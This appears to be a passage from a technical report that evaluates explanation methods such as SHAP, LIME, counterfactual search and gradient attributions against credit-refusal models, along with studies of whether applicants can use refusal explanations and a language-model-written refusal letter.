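The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default probability above 10% as refused, and sampled 3,000 people whom the tree ensemble would refuse. They then used nine tools, five from companies and four they set up themselves, to name four features behind each refusal. Four tools picked the features that, according to SHAP, raised the person's predicted risk most. Two ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, and three used LIME.

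The first test used the applicant's nearest neighbour, the person in the data most similar on the four named features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. Suppose a tool named income and the amount requested as the reasons for the refusal in the four-feature credit model. The average applicant has the same income and requests the same amount, but the lender approves the average applicant, so the tool would fail the test.

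The second test changed the four named features, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives the share of neighbours the model approved (lower is better) and the share of refusals the changes reversed (higher is better). The results for the two large models are averages.

| How the tool chose the features | Neighbours approved, large models | Refusals reversed, large models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
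|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the large models, LIME did little better than chance. Changing the features it named raised the predicted risk slightly on average. SHAP did much better, but only when the tool kept the signs. For the two tools that ranked SHAP scores by absolute size, the model approved about 19% of the neighbours, compared with 4% when the signs were kept. The scores came from the same kind of calculation, so much of the difference probably comes from listing features that had helped the applicant.

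On the logistic regression, SHAP does better than LIME on the neighbour test but worse on the reversal test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two standard measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the named features are enough to produce the output without the others, and comprehensiveness measures whether the output changes when those features are removed. The neighbour test resembles sufficiency because it holds the named features roughly constant and lets the rest vary. The reversal test instead changes the named features and keeps the rest the same.

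The neighbour test also has a weakness. People who match on one feature tend to match on features correlated with it, so a tool could pass by naming a feature the model never uses. The second test guards against this, because changing an unused feature has no effect. Blattner and Spiess also compared each named feature with its closest correlate. On the large models, changing the features named by the four sign-keeping SHAP tools always lowered the average risk more than changing their closest correlates, but for LIME this was true in only 56% of cases.

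### Different reasons for the same refusal

Two tools can both do well on these tests and still give the same person different reasons. On the large models, pairs of sign-keeping SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of the four features, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. For pairs of LIME tools, the averages were 0.3 and 1.1, respectively.

Some of this disagreement would not appear in a letter. A large model may have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different ones. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, the four SHAP tools' average agreement on the large models rose from 1.8 to 2.25. Sorting by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but that scheme had only four categories, so even unrelated lists would often have matched.

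Two good tools agree on 2.25 of four reasons on average, so nearly two of the reasons still depend on which tool the lender bought. The tests can't show which list contains the principal reasons, because both lists may describe applicants the model tends to refuse.

The study also provides evidence about the answer key in the 2018 experiment. The logistic regression and the small neural network used the same 44 features and training data. Yet when the sign-keeping SHAP tools explained both models' predictions for the same person, the two lists shared only 7% of their features on average. Errors in the tools' output may account for part of this difference, but the result is still a strong reason not to grade explanations of a network by a regression's weights.

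### Would acting on the reasons have led to approval?

The reversals in the earlier table suggest that changing the named features usually wouldn't reverse a decision. Even with the best tools, changing all four brought at most 15% of applicants below the 10% limit on the large models. Many had started far above it, and four features can seldom make a large difference in a model with hundreds. The researchers also changed each feature separately, whereas paying off a debt would change several at once.

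They therefore separately asked six companies to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each person approved within a year. They also told the companies which features could change in that time and by how much those features usually did.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
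| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Tree ensemble | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for the tree ensemble got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes to each person's record. Nobody could follow that many changes as advice, although many of the features would change together if someone paid down a debt. The improvement could also be smaller than predicted, as in Blattner and Spiess's example of someone who reduces a card balance by taking out a personal loan.

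These proposals often involved features that the same company had not named as reasons. Depending on the model, between 25% and 37% of applicants received two lists with no features in common. We should expect this if contributions and counterfactuals explain different things about a decision, and it occurred with commercial tools on real credit records.

The study has several limitations. Its models had not gone through the repeated checks and revisions that a lender's would. The bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns features into phrases. They applied the same 10% limit to every model and used the tree ensemble to choose the 3,000 people, so the other models would have approved some of them from the start. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender.

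The published results don't identify the companies either. One of them, Zest AI, has since reported its own experiment, which its *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) presents as validating the accuracy of the company's reasons for refusal. A company's test of a product it sells is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation, and readers can't use the masked results to confirm the claim.

### A counterfactual search on credit approvals

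Sanderson and colleagues tested GradCFA on a public set of 690 credit applications with 14 features. GradCFA scores features by their average gradients during a search for counterfactuals. Their neural network classified 82% of the test cases correctly. GradCFA gave its highest scores to prior default and income, and SHAP gave its highest score to the same feature as GradCFA.

To check the scores, they fixed one feature at a time and searched again. They measured success by the average probability of approval that the network gave to the resulting profiles:

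| Feature held fixed | Average probability of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Debt | 0.77 |
| Income | 0.54 |
| Prior default | 0.37 |

With prior default fixed, the search ran out of attempts without producing usable counterfactuals. With income fixed, it produced some, but they barely passed and looked much less like real applicants. The scores therefore identified features that the search needed. This doesn't show that they explain why the network refused someone, because the same search produced both the scores and the test of them. The researchers also tuned GradCFA's settings on the test cases, which may have made the results look better than they should.

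One of Sanderson and colleagues' examples shows why a score without a sign is risky. The refused applicant's record has a 0 for prior default, which should mean no default. In all five counterfactuals that led to approval, this value changed to 1 and the applicant's debt went up. Sanderson and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive and suggest that the model may have learned something inconsistent, or that other strengths made up for the defaults. The column may also be coded the other way round. Prior default was the top-ranked feature, so a lender that copied it into a letter would cite "prior default" to someone whose record appears to show none.

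### Can people use an explanation?

An accurate reason helps an applicant only if they can do something with it, such as spot a mistake. Researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the University of Warwick tested this with 8,860 adults in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). Participants imagined being each of five credit applicants. For each one, they saw an algorithm's decision and had to accept or challenge it, earning money for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong, either because the algorithm had used incorrect data or because its rule was flawed.

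Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. The first described all the data available to the algorithm. The second named only the features that mattered to the decision, like a US refusal notice. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule.

On average, people judged the decisions best when they saw the description of the data. The description helped them notice flaws in the rule, such as the algorithm ignoring a relevant fact about the applicant. But it made them worse at noticing incorrect data, which is one of the errors that US notices are supposed to reveal. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident challenging it, but their judgement was worse on average.

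Belton and colleagues suggest that more information may hide the error, or that people who can see the rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The applicants were imaginary and the algorithm was much simpler than a real lender's, so the best kind of explanation could differ in practice. The gap between confidence and performance still matters for testing, because a lender that only asked customers whether its letters were helpful could choose the wrong letters.

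Advice can also fail because it leaves out a condition. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a decision tree, trained on German loan data, that refuses an applicant with no savings. The counterfactual advice is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. This would lead to approval only if the applicant did not also open a current account, a step many people would consider harmless or even helpful. The paper proposes stating such conditions alongside the advice, and argues that without them a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how the model behaves on similar inputs.

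### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn attributions into a letter that is easier to read than a list of feature names. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives an example that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP scores for a refused applicant in the German Credit data. The credit model estimated the applicant's risk at 70%, above the limit of 25%. The letter named the 48-month repayment period as the main problem and compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It then mentioned the balance in the applicant's current account, and correctly described their credit history as a strength.

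The paper rates this letter as fully faithful because it reported the values, signs and order of the SHAP scores correctly. That check doesn't test whether the scores reflect the credit model, so a letter that accurately repeated a wrong attribution would get the same rating. One good letter also can't show how often a language model makes mistakes, and fluent writing could make a bad attribution more convincing.

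### What examiners check

According to an account of CFPB examinations on LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, lenders should, among other steps, rigorously test and validate the reasons they give for refusing credit. We can't tell from this advice how many refused applicants received wrong reasons. To measure that, an examiner would need the refusal letters, the applicants' data and the version of the model that made each decision.

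### Evidence about gradient-based methods

Most of these results concern SHAP or LIME, and some of the models were tree ensembles, for which ordinary gradients are useless. Only the 2018 study tested integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on a credit network. It found that the baseline can affect the explanation as much as the applicant does. This is its more dependable finding because it doesn't rely on the regression's weights. GradCFA also uses gradients, but its scores have no signs.

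None of these studies tested input-times-gradient on individual refusals. Katakam's benchmark applied it to real card-default records, but only in a ranking averaged over all customers.

The strong results for SHAP apply to integrated gradients only where the two methods agree. They agree when they use the same baseline and the network is smooth and has no interactions between features. For other networks, the FinRegLab study doesn't show which method would do better.

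The warning about signs also applies to gradient-based methods. Both FinRegLab tests need only the model, a set of applicants and a list of named features for each refusal, so a lender with a neural network could run them on integrated gradients and input-times-gradient. It would use its own refusals and the baseline it plans to use when generating reasons for its letters.
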